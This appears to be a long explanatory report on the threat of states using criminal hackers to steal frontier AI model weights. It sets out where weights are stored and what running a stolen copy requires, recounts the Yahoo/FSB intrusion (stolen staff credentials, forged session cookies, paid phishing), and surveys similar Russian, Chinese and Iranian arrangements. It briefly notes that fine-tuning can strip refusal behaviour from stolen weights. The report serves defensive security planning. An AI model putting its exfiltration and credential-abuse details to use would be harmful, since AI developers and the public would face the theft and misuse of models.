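# Theft of Frontier AI Model Weights by States Working Through Criminal Hackers

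## Model weights and who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers an artificial intelligence model learns in training. They determine what the model can do, and a company stores them as one very large file or a set of files. Anyone with a complete copy and suitable computers can run the model without the company's permission or knowledge. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore keep the weights of their most capable models, known as frontier models, to themselves and sell access to the models' answers.

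Defenders plan around threat models, which are explicit descriptions of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which routes they could use. In one threat model, an intelligence service directs or pays criminal hackers, who use stolen and reused logins to enter an AI company and steal a copy of its model weights. How plausible this is depends partly on how weights differ from the passwords and customer records that hackers usually take.

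### Size and cost

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a long series of layers, which multiply them by grids of weights, numbers that mean little individually. The last layer predicts the next token. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them over trillions of tokens to improve the predictions.

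The size of a model file is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the number of bits each one takes up. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 for anyone to download, has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Before the release, the cloud platform company Northflank calculated that at four bits each, these would take up 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the chip maker AMD (2026), because Moonshot AI stored some of the weights at higher precision. At sixteen bits throughout, the same model would fill more than 5.5 terabytes. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, says the larger version of its V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. The American companies seldom publish such figures, but RAND (2024), a research organisation, used outside estimates to put OpenAI's GPT-4 in the terabytes too.

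RAND singled out the weights for protection because they combine everything that is hard about building a frontier model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developing a model costs more than these figures suggest, because most of the spending goes on experiments before the final training run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released.

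Budgets have grown since then. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion.

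A thief saves only part of that money. As Epoch AI points out, a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost, so the cost of catching up is a better measure of what a stolen copy is worth. The stolen file also contains the trained model but not the methods used to make it. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on defence against states, treated those methods as a separate target that is harder to guard, since an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code.

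### Where the copies sit

The first copy of the weights is created on the training cluster, the thousands of linked chips on which the company trains the model. Training programs usually save their progress at intervals, so part-trained versions are stored alongside the final one. Researchers then load the weights onto research systems to test the model or to fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. Staff also use the model internally. The servers that answer the public need their own copies, and a company with millions of users needs many, because every group of chips that runs the model has to hold the full set of weights in memory. RAND's list of places to protect also includes machines belonging to another organisation that runs the model itself.

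Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become rarer.

Many of the data centres Anthropic uses belong to other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell it computing power and resell its Claude models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. A data centre needs a copy of a model to run it, so these arrangements very probably put weights on partners' premises. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans data centres of its own. These would give it more direct control over some copies but also more sites to guard.

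The people who can access a copy of the weights include the researchers who fine-tune the model, the engineers who keep the servers running, and the administrators of storage and cloud systems. Training jobs, the software that answers users, and the tools that send new versions to the servers also need access, and anyone who controls one of these programs has the same access it does.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to model weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggests that companies give staff an interface that lets them use the weights without copying them. This eases the dispute somewhat, because most work with a model does not require permission to read the whole file. The interface protects equally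 against dishonest employees and outsiders who have taken over an honest employee's account.

Encryption gives only partial protection because the weights must be decrypted while the model runs, when someone with deep access to the machine may be able to steal them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discusses confidential computing as a remedy. With this technique, the chip processes the weights inside a sealed area that even the cloud provider's administrators cannot see into. RAND considered it unready for production in mid-2024. By 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI were working on it together, as were Amazon and Anthropic, but Gekker and colleagues still describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems.

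*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that a model kept for internal use is probably no easier to steal than one offered to the public, and possibly harder. A model offered to the public tends to have more copies on more machines, which would explain the difference.

### What a thief needs to run the model

To use the file, a thief also needs chips with enough memory to hold it, the model's architecture, and software that loads the weights and performs the calculations in the right order. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, what each one does and how they connect.

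The hardware is a modest obstacle for a state. AMD ran Kimi K3 on eight of its data-centre chips, which fit on a single platform. The weights and the working memory for one very long text took up about 71 per cent of each chip's capacity, and the system completed a standard set of 1,319 mathematics problems as a check. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for serving many people at once, Northflank reported. An intelligence service that wanted a private copy for its own analysts and hackers would need closer to eight chips than 64. Running a model costs little compared with training it. RAND's estimate for GPT-4 was under half a cent per thousand tokens.

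Anyone who wants to run Kimi K3 can find its architecture in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the model, and can use the serving software and instructions that AMD published. Someone who stole a closed model would have to find or rebuild both the architecture and the software. RAND did not expect this to delay a thief for long, because the architecture is a small piece of information that many employees need to know, and its outline may be recoverable from the structure of the weights. The software may be harder to replace if the company wrote its own for unusual chips. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from four suppliers. Still, any country with its own AI developers can staff this engineering work.

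Once someone else is running a stolen copy of a model, the company can no longer see their requests or refuse them. Part of the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights themselves, but Gekker and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a fairly small number of examples removed this tendency and left the model's abilities intact.

### How weights differ from account records

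Most publicly known details of large data thefts concern account records, such as names, email addresses, passwords and security questions. Stealing model weights differs from stealing these records in three ways, some of which favour the thief and some the defender.

One difference is the value of a partial theft. Each account record stands alone, so a thief interrupted after copying one per cent of a database of 500 million users leaves with five million usable records. A model has no such separable pieces. This is true even of Kimi K3, which uses only 16 of its 896 sub-networks, called experts, for any given token. Different tokens call on different experts, and AMD found that all of them had to stay loaded. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. The assumption is reasonable,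 though the paper does not measure it. If it holds, a defender who notices the theft halfway through can still prevent most of the loss, which makes the time needed to move a terabyte or more a central question.

A company cannot cancel stolen model weights the way it can reset a stolen password or a bank can replace a stolen card. It can shut the intruder out and withdraw the model from sale, but the copy will still work on a machine the company cannot reach. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

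Stolen model weights lose value as better models come out, whereas stolen personal details may stay useful to a spy for many years. By the end of July 2026, someone who had stolen Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could have downloaded Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for free and had a model that scored higher on DeepSWE, a test of programming ability. Moonshot's own results give Kimi K3 a score of 67.5, against 59.0 for Opus 4.8, 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 was further behind Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where it scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3.

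A stolen frontier model may stay ahead of other models for months rather than years, and a copy taken before release would stay ahead longest. Even after it falls behind, a model that can find flaws in software will still find them a year later, which may be enough for an intelligence service. A service that keeps its access to the company can also steal the next version.

### From a login to a copied file

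The threat model has three parties. The intelligence service wants the model, and one of its officers, the handler, chooses the target and receives what is stolen. The criminal intermediary is a hacker or group outside the state that breaks in for pay, protection or both. US prosecutors described such an arrangement in the theft of Yahoo's user data. The AI company holds the weights and cannot keep them offline, because its income depends on servers that use them to answer customers at all hours. RAND grades criminal groups and state operations separately on its scale of attackers, so it is unclear where a combination of the two belongs.

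The intermediary usually starts with a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, key, cookie or token. The hacker may steal one, buy one or trick an employee into giving one up. Credential reuse means using a password from one service, or secrets found in an account there, to enter accounts at another. A session cookie or token is a small piece of data that keeps a user logged in, so whoever holds it may not need a password. The system treats an attacker who has one of these credentials as a member of staff.

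The first account an intruder compromises rarely has access to the weights. The intruder has to move from it to accounts with wider permissions until one of them can reach a system that holds a copy. The intruder then has to move the weights out of the victim's systems, which is called exfiltration, and deliver them to the handler, whose service needs the chips and software to run them. Failure at any step stops the theft, at least until the intruder finds a way around it.

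Instead of using a login, an attacker may exploit a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. A state that can afford zero-days may still choose a login because it is cheaper. RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine categories, one of which is credentials. The list also includes bribery, tampering with suppliers and physical break-in. RAND warns that strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another.

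The AI experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted consistently reported that foreign states were actively targeting American AI capabilities. The group was small, its testimony doesn't describe the incidents behind it, and several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security. Direct evidence that states use criminal hackers to steal model weights is thin. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that they knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The case for the threat therefore has to come from court records, intelligence reports, surveys, breach investigations, calculations of transfer time, expert estimates and the AI companies' own security record.

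## The Yahoo case in the court record

On 15 March 2017 US prosecutors announced charges against two criminal hackers and two officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), a successor to the KGB. They accused the four of stealing data on more than 500 million Yahoo accounts and using it to read the email of journalists, officials and business people. These were the first US criminal charges against Russian officials for hacking, according to TRT World's *US indicts Russian spies, hackers over massive Yahoo breach*. The case has the same three parties as the threat model, with Yahoo in place of the AI company, although the stolen data was nothing like an AI model.

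Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment*, which a grand jury in California approved in February 2017. An indictment sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove, without the defense's side. Only one of the four defendants, Karim Baratov, has answered the charges in court, and his job was to break into mailboxes at companies other than Yahoo. The account of the break-in at Yahoo remains an allegation, except for the parts that Yahoo or a regulator has confirmed.

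### Two officers and two hackers

Prosecutors said the handlers were Dmitry Dokuchaev and his superior, Igor Sushchin. Dokuchaev worked in the FSB's Center for Information Security, also known as Center 18. Sushchin had a cover job as head of information security at a Russian investment bank, where he monitored the staff's communications. The grand jury did not know whether the bank was aware that he worked for the FSB. A third officer, whom prosecutors did not name, was the senior FSB official in Center 18 and helped with some of the targets.

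Center 18 also investigates computer crime. When announcing the charges, McCord pointed out that it was the FBI's point of contact in Moscow on such cases (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Mary B. McCord Delivers Remarks at Press Conference*). The FBI therefore had to go through a unit that was allegedly using a hacker when it wanted Russian help in arresting one.

That hacker was Alexsey Belan, who was 29 when the charges became public. US grand juries had already indicted him in 2012 and 2013 over intrusions at three online retailers. Police in a European country arrested him in June 2013 at the request of the United States, but he escaped to Russia before he could be extradited, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*. In July 2013 Interpol issued a Red Notice asking member countries, including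 Russia, to arrest him. Prosecutors say the FSB officers put him to work instead of arresting him, and that the conspiracy began by January 2014, about seven months after his arrest in Europe.

Baratov, who was 22, lived in Canada and ran a hacking business that he advertised to Russian speakers. He charged the officers about $100 for each mailbox he opened. Prosecutors list payments to him but none to Belan, whose reward seems to have been his freedom and the chance to steal for himself.

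### From a staff login to the user database

The group entered Yahoo's network in early 2014. Prosecutors say Belan did this partly by stealing employees' credentials and logging in with them. This is the most relevant step in the case for anyone guarding an AI company's logins, but the indictment covers it in one sentence, and prosecutors did not explain whose credentials he took, how he got them or what other means he used.

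Belan then looked for valuable targets inside Yahoo. In September 2014 the intruders scanned the corporate network from one of Yahoo's own servers and stole information about its layout. Their most important finds were the User Database and the Account Management Tool. The User Database held account holders' names, recovery email addresses and phone numbers, security questions and answers, and a cryptographic value for each account. Yahoo used the Account Management Tool to view and change those records. By October Dokuchaev was using the tool to look people up, and on 30 October the group planted code on the network that would make it easier to get back in.

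On or about 10 November 2014, Belan copied at least part of a backup of the User Database to a computer he controlled. Prosecutors charged a further theft from the database on 12 December. The first large copy therefore came eight to ten months after the first entry. Yahoo could have caught the intruders in that time, though they may have been slow only because nobody was hurrying them.

Like model weights, the backup was a bulk file or set of files, and AI companies keep backups of their models too. Belan moved it by an ordinary method of file transfer, and prosecutors did not say how large it was or how long the copying took. But Belan did not need all of it. Prosecutors accused him of taking "at least a portion" of the database. That portion covered more than 500 million accounts, each usable without the rest, unlike the parts of a model.

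Once Belan had gained access, the officers did much of the work themselves. Dokuchaev looked up accounts and opened mailboxes. In July 2015 he sent Sushchin a forged cookie for one account, with instructions for using it. In such an operation against an AI company, a criminal and then an intelligence officer could use the same access to the company's network.

### Forged cookies

The intruders forged the session cookies that kept Yahoo's users logged in. Yahoo's servers treated anyone with a forged cookie as a user who had already logged in, so the intruders did not need the username or password. A second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone, would probably not have helped, because the intruders skipped the login.

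While the group had access to Yahoo's network, they ran their own programs there to produce cookies. They also forged cookies on computers outside Yahoo, which required a cryptographic value unique to the target's account, called a nonce. Yahoo kept the nonces in the User Database, so the group got them from the stolen backup.

Yahoo changed an account's nonce every time the user changed the password. A cookie forged from the backup carried the nonce from early November 2014, so it worked only until the user next changed the password. The intruders' attempts failed on accounts whose passwords had been changed after the theft. Users who had not changed their passwords since then were exposed, including some who had chosen a new one just before Belan made his copy.

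Prosecutors used this pattern as evidence. They compared the dates of the victims' last password changes with the attempts to use forged cookies. The cookies worked if the password had last been changed before the theft and failed if it had been changed afterward. The results would have no reason to divide at that date if the intruders had obtained their nonces from somewhere else. A court could check few other parts of the indictment so directly against a company's records.

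The indictment describes these failures only for cookies made outside Yahoo. A new password presumably gave less protection against cookies made inside the company, where the intruders' programs could use the current records.

Still, each new password made part of the stolen copy useless, and Yahoo could have made most of the rest useless by requiring every user to choose a new one. The copy stayed useful for a long time against users who kept their old passwords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the group lost access to Yahoo's network in September 2016 but kept using the stolen information until at least December. On 8 October Belan was searching the mailboxes of at least 15 Yahoo users for gift cards, and on 22 October someone in the group got into the accounts of a French transport company's chief technology officer.

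The group used forged cookies to read the contents of more than 6,500 accounts, about one for every 77,000 in the stolen data. The officers therefore used the database mainly as a directory to find the few people they cared about. Belan used many more cookies in a scheme of his own.

### From one account to the next

The Account Management Tool could display a particular user's record but could not search the text of all records, whereas the officers could search the stolen database offline. Many users had given a work email address as their recovery address, which Yahoo would use to contact them if they were locked out. Searching the database for recovery addresses at a given company therefore gave the officers a list of people who probably worked there. They could then use the tool and forged cookies to get into those people's personal mailboxes.

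Prosecutors say the group targeted employees of webmail and cloud companies because it wanted to exploit the companies' networks and use the employees' mailboxes to help it get into other accounts. On 26 February 2016 Dokuchaev opened the Yahoo accounts of three officers of an American cloud storage company. Two months later he opened the account of a senior officer at a Russian webmail provider.

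Belan searched the mailboxes he entered for credentials he could reuse to get into other services. In August 2015, he searched one account for "password" and for phrases about Google, Apple and iTunes accounts. A month later, he opened the account of an officer of an American technology company and searched it for the company's name together with "password", for the officer's work address, and for "VPN". Staff commonly use a VPN, or virtual private network, to reach their employer's internal systems from home.

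It is unclear how far the attempts got. Prosecutors did not allege that Belan found a working password in that mailbox, or that the group entered the network of the technology company or the cloud storage company. The step from an employee's private email to the employer's systems is central to the threat model, but the indictment alleges only that the group intended and prepared to take it.

There is better evidence that the group moved from one mailbox to another. On 9 October 2014 the group used the account tool to look up the head of a metals company in a country bordering Russia. They replaced his recovery address with one of Dokuchaev's, and Dokuchaev then changed the password. The old recovery address was a Google account, and the next day Dokuchaev asked Baratov to break into it. In March 2016 the group opened an International Monetary Fund official's mailbox and searched it for a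 banker's Google address. Three weeks later Dokuchaev gave that address to Baratov too.

The group also targeted the spouses and children of people it was interested in, to learn more about those people. Sushchin had staff at his own bank targeted, including a board member and that member's secretary, as well as the board member's wife. The group opened one Yahoo account that it wrongly believed belonged to an officer of the bank. Six months later, Sushchin and Dokuchaev prepared an email to the officer that appeared to come from the Russian tax service.

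Dokuchaev asked Baratov to break into at least 80 accounts, at least 50 of them at Google. He assigned more than 30 of the Google accounts on a single day, 10 October 2014. Baratov sent each target an email that appeared to come from their email provider and led them to a fake login page, where they typed in their passwords. He then sent Dokuchaev proof that he had access and handed over the password once he was paid. The price was $104.20 on 17 November 2015.

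Baratov's success rate is disputed. Prosecutors wrote that he often succeeded, and they counted at least 18 users at providers other than Yahoo whose accounts the group had entered. The Register's *Canadian! fella! admits! hacking! Gmail! inboxes! amid! Yahoo! megahack!* (2017) reports that his lawyers said he got into only eight of the 80 accounts before he stopped. The charges list eight passwords that he delivered between December 2014 and March 2016. Two were for the same account, probably because its owner had changed the first. Even at a success rate of one in ten, the arrangement was cheap for the FSB, since Baratov asked for payment only when he got in. Prosecutors said only that he received "at least $1,000" in money and other things of value in one year.

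The two hackers' methods called for different defences. A phishing-resistant login, which depends on a physical key or device, would have stopped Baratov, because nothing a target typed into a fake page would have let him in. It would not have stopped the forged cookies, which depended on a secret that Yahoo held. Users could protect themselves from those only by changing their passwords, and they had no particular reason to do so while they did not know of the theft.

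### Belan's own business

Belan used his access to Yahoo to make money. On 10 November 2014, the day prosecutors say he stole the database, he also changed code on Yahoo's search engine so that people who searched for erectile dysfunction drugs saw a link that led them, through another company's website, to an online pharmacy. The pharmacy paid him a commission for the visitors.

In a larger scheme between about March and July 2015, Belan forged cookies for more than 30 million accounts, up to tens of thousands at a time. He used them to steal the users' contact lists for spammers, who get better results when a message seems to come from someone the recipient knows. He also went through mailboxes looking for credit card and gift card numbers, at least eight of them on one day in June. In July he got into the accounts of 14 employees of a Swiss firm that handled bitcoin, though prosecutors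 did not say whether he did this for himself or for the officers.

According to the indictment, the officers not only left Belan alone but also helped him. On 25 July 2016, Dokuchaev sent him information about FSB investigations of hackers and the methods the FSB used to identify them, including its use of informants. U.S. Department of Justice lawyers say this would have helped him avoid the police outside Russia as well. A criminal cannot easily get such help elsewhere.

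The intermediary's own fraud both helped and hurt the FSB. It cost the service no money and made a state operation look like ordinary crime. But altering a public search engine and forging millions of cookies gave Yahoo many more chances to notice the intruders than reading a few thousand mailboxes would have. Defenders who find spam or card fraud behind an intrusion therefore cannot rule out an intelligence service.

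### What Yahoo knew

Yahoo noticed the intrusion within weeks of the theft. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, later investigated why the public heard nothing about it for almost two years. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018), Yahoo's security team had concluded by December 2014 that hackers associated with Russia had stolen database files on at least 108 million users, and had probably taken the whole database. The team called this data the company's "crown jewels". It also found that the hackers had entered the mailboxes of 26 users connected to Russia.

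The head of security reported the theft to senior managers and the legal team within days. Yahoo warned only the 26 users. Its security staff saw the same hackers target the database throughout 2015 and into 2016. By June 2016, a new head of security believed that state hackers had stolen the whole database in several intrusions. The next month, Yahoo agreed to sell its main business to Verizon, a telecommunications company, and stated in the contract that it knew of no serious breach.

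Yahoo disclosed the theft on 22 September 2016. Its market value fell by nearly $1.3 billion the next day, and Verizon later cut its purchase price by $350 million. The company agreed to pay a $35 million SEC penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Journalists sometimes confuse this theft with one in 2013, which Yahoo announced in December 2016 and which affected more accounts.

Yahoo's security team understood within about a month roughly what it had lost and to whom, yet the intruders kept their access until September 2016 and users kept their old passwords. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but AI companies may have left thefts undisclosed. A company that is about to sell itself or its shares has strong reasons to keep quiet, and Yahoo did so for 21 months.

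### Arrests and sentences

Canadian police arrested Baratov on 14 March 2017, the day before prosecutors announced the charges. He did not fight extradition, and in November he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy and eight of aggravated identity theft. He admitted trying to hack more than 11,000 accounts since 2010, including at least 80 for one of the FSB officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Hacker Who Conspired With And Aided Russian FSB Officers Pleads Guilty*.

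In May 2018 a judge in San Francisco sentenced Karim Baratov to five years in prison. His lawyers had asked for 45 months, The Washington Times (2018) reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *International Hacker-For-Hire Who Conspired With And Aided Russian FSB Officers Sentenced* records that he also had to pay a $250,000 fine, which took all his remaining assets.

One of Baratov's lawyers told The Register that Baratov had no idea who his client was and first learned of the FSB's involvement from the indictment. A defence lawyer would be expected to say this, but it fits how Baratov worked, since strangers found him through advertisements and paid him online. If it is true, a criminal intermediary can take part in a state's operation without knowing it, and will have little to tell investigators about the people behind it.

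Dokuchaev was probably in a Russian prison by the time the charges became public. Russian authorities had arrested him and three other men in December 2016, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Jails Last FSB Scandal Suspect for Treason* (2019). In March 2017, US officials were not sure that the arrested man was the one they had charged, according to SiliconANGLE's *Two Russian agents, two others indicted in massive 2014 Yahoo hack* (2017), but later reports treat them as the same person.

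Russia accused Dokuchaev of treason. According to RFE/RL's *Former FSB Employee Jailed For Six Years In High-Profile Treason Case*, the case concerned secrets about a Russian businessman and spammer that members of the group had allegedly passed to Western intelligence. In April 2019 a military court sentenced Dokuchaev to six years. He had pleaded guilty and, by one Russian report, testified against his superior at Center 18, Sergei Mikhailov, who got 22 years. RFE/RL adds that Mikhailov's role was recognisable in the US indictment, although prosecutors had not named him. The trials were closed, and Fox Business' *Russian security officer convicted of treason* describes the details as murky. None of these reports mentions a Russian charge over Yahoo, so the sentences are not evidence for or against the American case.

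### Charges without a trial

Baratov's sentencing is the last court date listed on the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. v. Dmitry Dokuchaev, et al*. No court has tried Belan, Sushchin or Dokuchaev, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Russia. Former FSB officers who travel abroad occasionally end up in American courts. RFE/RL's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* reports that one former officer, arrested by Thai police in Phuket, pleaded not guilty in Boston in 2026 to unrelated hacking charges.

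Some parts of the Yahoo story are better supported than others. Baratov's guilty plea supports the claim that an FSB officer assigned mailboxes to a criminal and paid for the passwords, though the plea meant that no jury examined the evidence. The theft of the database is also well supported, since Yahoo announced it and the company's own security team had traced it to hackers associated with Russia. But the SEC's order names neither Belan nor the officers. Only the prosecutors allege that the FSB sheltered Belan, gave him his tasks and warned him about investigations, and no defence lawyer has yet had the chance to challenge these allegations. The prosecutors give exact dates and the contents of messages between the defendants, which suggests that they had seen the correspondence and were not merely guessing from technical traces.

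The case may also be unusual because investigators solved it. The group included a man whom the FBI had been hunting for years and another who lived in Canada, within reach of the police. Baratov had been so careless that Krebs on Security, a site that covers computer crime, connected him with his hacking services after about ten minutes of online searching. An intelligence service that used more careful people, all of them living in Russia, might never appear in an American court file. Nobody knows how many such operations there have been, so an AI company cannot use the Yahoo case to estimate how likely one is.

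## How other intelligence services use criminals, and why

The FSB allegedly protected Belan and paid Baratov for each mailbox. Other intelligence services have made similar deals with criminals, and some have hired whole companies or disguised their own hackers as a ransomware gang. None of the known cases involves model weights, but they help in judging the threat model because they show how much of an operation a service will leave to outsiders and what the outsiders do with what they steal.

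### Protection in return for favours

Many ransomware gangs, which scramble a victim's files and demand money to restore them, work from Russia and avoid Russian victims. Russian authorities have mostly left them alone. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a study by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about hackers, argues that since 2023 the state has moved from tolerating these criminals to actively managing them, sheltering those it finds useful and arresting some of the others.

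Recorded Future concludes that the Russian state treats money launderers as expendable, but not hackers with ties to its intelligence services. The main evidence is a contrast in arrests. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex, an exchange they accused of laundering criminals' money. About a week later Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests connected with Cryptex and a related payment system. But Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against four members of the Trickbot gang on the European Union's most-wanted list. One of them was Vitalii Kovalev, whom German authorities also call the leader of Conti, a closely linked gang. The same pattern might appear if Russian police simply made the easiest arrests.

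Leaked messages between members of the two gangs give some idea of the favours. One member, "Professor", supplied a list for Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, to review. He also knew that his contacts in the foreign intelligence service, the SVR, wanted information about COVID-19, though it is unclear whether he was their informant or was bribing them. In July 2020 Conti broke into Academi, an American private military contractor, and the Russian government seems to have received some of the files. Recorded Future could not tell whether anyone had ordered the break-in.

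The study's summary describes "tasking-level coordination" between gang leaders and Russian intelligence. The evidence in the body is weaker, and Recorded Future uses the word "anecdotal" there. Kovalev's link to the FSB, for example, is based on another criminal's remark about someone called "Bentley", a nickname that Recorded Future lists for two of the four wanted men.

Western governments have directly linked Evil Corp, a Russian gang that stole more than $100 million from banks and their customers, to the FSB. When the US Treasury sanctioned the gang in December 2019, it said that the leader, Maksim Yakubets, was working for the FSB as of 2017 and that his tasks included stealing confidential documents. Britain's National Crime Agency said in October 2024 that Yakubets's father-in-law, a former senior FSB official, had used his influence to protect the gang. Both governments have access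 to secret intelligence, but no court has tested their claims.

Jiang, a Chinese hacker whom US prosecutors charged in 2020 over intrusions that researchers call APT41, described this kind of bargain himself. According to the indictment, he boasted of being "very close" to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. He and an associate agreed that this connection protected him, even from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, "unless something very big happens". Jiang may have been exaggerating to impress the associate, but the two men had no reason to invent the limit on his protection.

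APT41's hackers seem to have been criminals before they worked for the state. John Hultquist, an analyst at the security company FireEye, suggested in *U.S. accuses China of harboring hackers who targeted video game firms* (The Nation, Thailand) that the ministry may have co-opted them, since it would have had great leverage over them. Recruiting criminals this way gives a service people who already know how to break into companies.

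### Contractors and hackers who work on speculation

Chinese ministries also buy hacking from private companies. One such company, i-Soon, worked for the MSS, the Ministry of Public Security and the army. According to Recorded Future (2024), an anonymous person posted more than 500 of i-Soon's files online in February 2024, including contracts, lists of targets and staff chats. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, said in Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) that the files showed government demand driving a competitive market of hackers for hire.

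In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025), the company took in tens of millions of dollars and billed the Chinese ministries about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Baratov had asked the FSB for about $100 per inbox. Prosecutors do not explain the difference, but i-Soon's targets included the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia, which are presumably harder to break into than private webmail.

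The ministries ordered some of these intrusions. In other cases i-Soon broke in on its own initiative and tried to sell what it found to at least 43 of the two ministries' bureaus across the country. Freelancers did the same. Prosecutors accuse Yin Kecheng of stealing data that Zhou Shuai then sold through i-Soon, and they link Yin to the hack of the US Treasury in late 2024. Only some of the pair's customers had connections to the Chinese government or military.

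Hackers who work speculatively skip the first step of the threat model, in which a handler chooses the target. A freelancer could go after an AI company without instructions if they reasonably expected some bureau to pay for what they stole.

The case of Xu Zewei, whom Italy extradited to the United States in April 2026, involves closer direction. Prosecutors say he worked for Shanghai Powerock Network while officers of the MSS and its Shanghai bureau directed his hacking (Help Net Security, *Alleged Chinese hacker extradited to US over cyberattacks targeting COVID-19 research*, 2026). The charges cover February 2020 to June 2021. During that time, Xu and others allegedly broke into American universities to steal research on COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests, and Xu allegedly told the Shanghai bureau that he had got into a Texas university's network. Prosecutors also connect him to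 HAFNIUM, a campaign against Microsoft email servers that compromised more than 12,700 American organisations.

Xu denies working for the Chinese government and says the Americans have the wrong man. If the charges are true, the ministry used a contractor to get scientific data that governments everywhere urgently wanted. This case resembles a theft of model weights more closely than i-Soon's work against dissidents and newspapers does.

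### Crime on the side

A service can keep its costs down by letting hackers steal for themselves, as the FSB allegedly did with Belan. The APT41 hackers took source code, customer data and the certificates that companies use to vouch for their software. They also used the same intrusions to deploy ransomware and mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including "Apt41" Actors, Charged*. Source code is more like model weights than Yahoo's account records are, because it is expensive to write, easy to copy and useful to a competitor. It is less clear who wanted the code, since prosecutors describe both work for the state and private profit, and stolen code could serve either.

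Hackers may also hide their side income from the state. In August 2024 the FBI and two other US agencies warned about an Iranian group, known to researchers as Pioneer Kitten or Fox Kitten, that spied for Iran's government. The group also gave ransomware crews access to victims' networks in return for a share of the ransom, without telling them it was in Iran. The agencies thought the Iranian government had probably not approved the ransomware work, because the hackers worried that officials would notice their cryptocurrency. These state-backed hackers sold access to criminals, apparently without the government's knowledge, which is the reverse of the arrangement in the threat model.

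### Bought tools and bought entry

A state can also buy the tools for a break-in from someone who takes no further part in it. In February 2026 a court in Washington sentenced Peter Williams, an Australian with a senior job at an American defence contractor, to 87 months in prison. He had pleaded guilty to stealing eight components of hacking tools over three years and selling them to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, for cryptocurrency worth up to $4 million (Anews, *US sentences Australian man to 87 months in prison*, 2026). The US attorney said the tools would have let Russia break into millions of devices. The public account does not show whether a Russian intelligence service received them.

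Williams did not need a hacker because his employer trusted him with the files. He sold to a private company, which further separated the theft from any state that wanted the tools. An AI company's employee could sell model weights in the same way.

Criminals also sell access to networks they have already broken into. *Romanian National Sentenced for Selling Access to Networks* (Gorge News Center, May 2026) reported a 56-month sentence for Catalin Dragomir, who broke into a computer at an Oregon state government office in June 2021 and sold access to it on the dark web. He gave the prospective buyer samples of personal data from the computer, and he sold access to many other networks. Nobody has suggested that a state was among his customers. But a seller like Dragomir may not know who his buyers are, just as Baratov, according to his lawyer, did not know he was working for the FSB.

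Another way to help is to supply servers. The FBI accuses Denis Obrezko, who appeared in a Boston court in June 2026, of buying a server and a domain name for Void Blizzard, a group that spies on organisations of interest to the Russian government. The group has hacked at least 11 American companies, according to CNA's *US charges suspected Russian hacker with facilitating cyber campaign*, using stolen session tokens to reach their email and cloud services. RFE/RL reports that Obrezko once worked for the FSB, so, unlike Baratov, he may not have been an outsider.

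### State hackers behind a criminal front

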